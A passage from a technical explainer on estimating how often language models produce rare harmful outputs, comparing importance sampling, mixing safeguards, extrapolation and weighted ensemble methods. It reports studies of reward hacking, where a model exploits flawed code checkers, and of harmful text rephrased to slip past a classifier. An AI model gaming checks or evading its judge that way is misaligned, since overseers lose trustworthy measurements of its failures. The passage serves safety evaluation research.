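Harmful outputs that the classifier misses won't necessarily become much more common after training. If the probability taken from the flagged outputs spread evenly over everything else, every other output would become less than 0.1 percent more likely. But in a neural network, changing the probability of one output also affects others. Making one insult less likely may do the same to similar insults the classifier misses, or it may lead the model to express the same thing in wording the classifier accepts. The ordinary reward term could also raise the probability of any harmful reply that scores above average, a form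 of over-optimization. The larger tests can't distinguish these possibilities. That would require a separate judge, preferably human, to rate samples from before and after training.

The two-token test partly avoids this problem because it used a word list, not the classifier, to define bad outputs. But a toxicity classifier probably flags most swear words, and the test did not cover harmful continuations that use polite words.

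### Why a proposal undercounts

Importance weights give an unbiased estimate of how often a model fails, but the estimate will usually be too low if the proposal rarely produces some kinds of failure.

Suppose a model fails with probability 0.001, in one of five ways that each have probability 0.0002. The proposal has learned one of these, which makes up half of its draws, and it produces the other four with a total probability of one in a million. In 1,000 draws, about 500 are failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.0004, so the estimate is 0.0002. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 6 percent, but the estimate is only a fifth of the true probability.

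The estimator is still unbiased because, about once in 1,000 such runs, one of the other failures appears with a weight of 800 and raises the estimate to about 0.8. The average over all runs is exactly 0.001, but hardly any single run gives an estimate near that.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. If μ is the true failure probability, a the proposal's failure rate and N the number of draws, then

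variance = (μ²/N) · [ (1 − a)/a + χ²/a ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the proposal's failures to the model's failures. The first part reflects how seldom the proposal fails, and the second how unevenly it covers the different ways of failing. Applied to the example, the formula gives the number of draws needed for a typical error of 10 percent:

| Drawing from | Failures in 1,000 draws | Usual estimate from 1,000 draws | Draws for a 10% error |
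|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1 | 0, 0.001 or 0.002 | 100,000 |
| A proposal that covers all five kinds evenly | 500 | 0.001 | 100 |
| A proposal that covers one kind | 500 | 0.0002 | 64 million |

The narrow proposal fails 500 times as often as the model, but by this measure it is 640 times less efficient than plain sampling. This can't be detected from the draws, as in the earlier example with outputs A and B, because an estimate of χ² from the batch would be zero when the true value is about 320,000. Yang and colleagues point out that estimates of this divergence can be least reliable when coverage is worst, because the missing failures contribute most of its value.

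A simple safeguard is to draw a tenth of the outputs from the original model and treat the mixture as the proposal. The mixture gives every output at least a tenth of its original probability, so no weight can exceed 10, and the method needs at most about ten times as many draws as plain sampling. A run of 1,000 draws would still usually miss the four other kinds of failure, but weights of 800 could no longer conceal the error.

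### An attempt to detect reward hacking early

In 2026, EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared such estimates with direct counts to see whether importance sampling could detect reward hacking during training, while it was still too rare to observe. The researchers used programming problems with deliberately flawed automatic checkers. A model counted as hacking a problem if its program exploited the flaw instead of solving the task. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of some kinds of hack and tested it on other kinds.

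The researchers directly measured the rate of hacking at a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model), with up to 64 attempts per problem. They also estimated the rate with importance sampling, in which the proposal wrote an opening to the model's reasoning that made hacking more likely, and the model wrote the rest.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Estimate divided by measurement |
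|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on only two hacks in roughly 10,000 attempts, but this uncertainty could explain only a factor of perhaps ten. The estimates approached the measurements only when hacking became common enough to count directly. At checkpoint 76, the estimated rate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability and reflects how uneven the weights were.

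The researchers traced the undercount to a kind of hack that the proposal seldom produced. The proposal's openings led the model to reason about the flaw from the start, but most hacks early in training seemed to be accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in a program that exploited the checker. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5 percent of the 56 observed hacks contained no word suggesting an exploit.

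Missing those hacks alone would make the estimate less than three times too low. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the other hacks, because the first such word typically appeared late. Its median position across the hacks at checkpoint 15 was 74 percent of the way through the reasoning, so an opening that mentions the exploit immediately misses most of these hacks as well. The researchers conclude that their method probably can't be used to train away rare hacks, since it routinely fails to produce the most likely ones.

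Although the estimated rates were wrong, the researchers could use their trend over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of hack would eventually occur in more than 10 percent of attempts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that emerged ranks above one that did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Over 16 cases, the AUC was 0.90 with the shortest series of checkpoints and 1.00 with a slightly longer one. It was 0.82 with openings from an unrelated model and 0.52 with openings written by a prompted language model.

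A perfect ranking of six positive and ten negative cases would happen by chance once in 8,008 tries. But eight of the negatives came from a control model that had never trained on hacks, so the test mostly distinguished one kind of training from another. The researchers call this much easier than predicting what will emerge in a real reinforcement-learning run. Only two negatives came from the model trained to hack, and ranking both below the six positives would happen by chance once in 28 tries. The estimate was also erratic, rising about 17,000-fold from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 6 and then falling 1,000-fold by checkpoint 15, while the measured rate rose steadily. The method is therefore promising as a warning signal, but a low estimate is not evidence that a model is safe.

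### Estimating without finding every failure

One response to missed failures is to avoid searching for them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, estimates how often a model that always picks its most likely next token will pick a particular token when given random inputs. When a search can't find any input that produces the token, importance sampling will probably return zero, so Wu and Hilton also test a method that extrapolates from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before choosing a token.

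Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the inputs did.

The recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently. The method first transforms the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this remaining dependence as a source of bias. For example, suppose the two parts always have the same size, which is large 1 percent of the time, but have independent random signs, so that they are uncorrelated. The probability that both are large and positive is 0.0025, but recombination gives 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which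 is 100 times too low. Extrapolation needs no example of the failure, but it relies on the independence assumption, and checking that may be as hard as finding an example.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, extrapolates from a set of test prompts to the larger set seen in deployment. It estimates each test prompt's probability of producing a given behaviour, fits a curve to the highest probabilities, and predicts how often prompts in deployment will exceed a level that no test prompt reached. The forecasts were accurate across the settings tested, but they depended heavily on the choice of curve. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extreme values and therefore severely underestimated how often they occur. For example, if prompts become ten times rarer with each step up in risk, placing the tail two steps too low makes the forecast frequency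 100 times too small.

Forecasts of this kind also need the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt. Jones and colleagues found that sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. This again underestimates the probability, because it omits every other wording of the same harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful output by importance sampling. Their proposal is an altered copy of the model, whose settings they choose with the cross-entropy method.

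Across five models and 313 harmful requests, their estimates from 1,000 draws generally agreed with counts from 10,000 draws of the original model. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The check excluded requests for which the 10,000 draws contained no harmful reply, which were about 82 percent of requests for the safest model, Olmo-3-7B. The agreement is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for failure rates around one in 10,000 and above, but some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, where the check could not detect undercounting.

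Angell and colleagues use a version of the mixing safeguard that mixes the two models' probabilities at each token instead of mixing whole outputs. If the original model contributes nine tenths at every token, the weight of one token can't exceed 1.11, but the weight of a 100-token reply can still reach about 38,000. They can also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, which limits this growth. Switching after ten tokens would cap the weight at 2.9.

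They also found that harmless rewordings could change a request's estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave with many users.

Yang and colleagues also used altered copies of a model as proposals, but checked their estimates on much rarer events. They chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For events that depend on the presence of particular tokens, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million. This figure accounts for training the proposal.

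With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, the error for events rarer than one in ten million stayed within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) in 95 percent of repeated runs, averaged over events. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, which would take impractically many draws with plain sampling. The test was favourable in that the presence of a token is easy to define and search for, whereas a harmful act may take many forms that nobody has listed.

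Liu and colleagues draw every token from the original model, so they don't need a proposal. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, pauses at intervals and groups the partial texts by how likely they seem to lead to the failure. It then continues about the same number of texts from each group and divides the group's total weight among them. Suppose that 98 of 100 partial texts look ordinary and two look risky. The next stage continues 50 of each. Each ordinary text now has a weight of 0.0196 and each risky one 0.0004, so the group totals remain 0.98 and 0.02. If ten of the risky texts end in failure and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated probability of failure is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004.

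Unlike ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, which can drop every story that looks unpromising, this method still gives half of the places to ordinary-looking openings. It therefore keeps some chance of finding failures that begin with nothing suspicious, like the accidental hacks in the EleutherAI study. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. Failures from ordinary openings can still be too rare to appear in a small run.

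### Missed by the search or by the judge

Yang and colleagues separate the signal that guides the search from the test that decides whether an output is a failure, and either can miss one. False positives in the signal mostly waste draws, because the test rejects them. False negatives are worse, because they can steer the proposal away from real failures and leave those failures with huge weights. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a broad signal, such as one that responds to any step the failure requires, even if most outputs with that step are harmless.

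Enough weighted draws can correct errors in the search signal, which are look-ahead errors, but not false negatives in the test itself, which are score errors. In the EleutherAI study, programs determined exactly whether a hack had occurred, so the undercount came entirely from the search. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges, and they warn that such judges make mistakes and could miss harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned system.

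To measure what a judge misses, people have to examine outputs that it has passed. In the classifier example, the missed harm has a probability of 0.0002. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one such case, reviewers would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen outputs that the classifier passed. To estimate the rate to within 10 percent, they would have to read about 500,000. A proposal guided by the same classifier can't reduce this work, because it is steered toward outputs that the classifier flags. A second classifier with different weaknesses might help, by selecting outputs on which the two disagree.

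When reviewers find missed cases, the designer will want to correct the test and recount the failures. A proposal trained for the old test may rarely produce the newly recognised failures, so reweighting its samples could undercount them again. Samples from Liu and colleagues' method still give an unbiased estimate under the new test and only need to be judged again.
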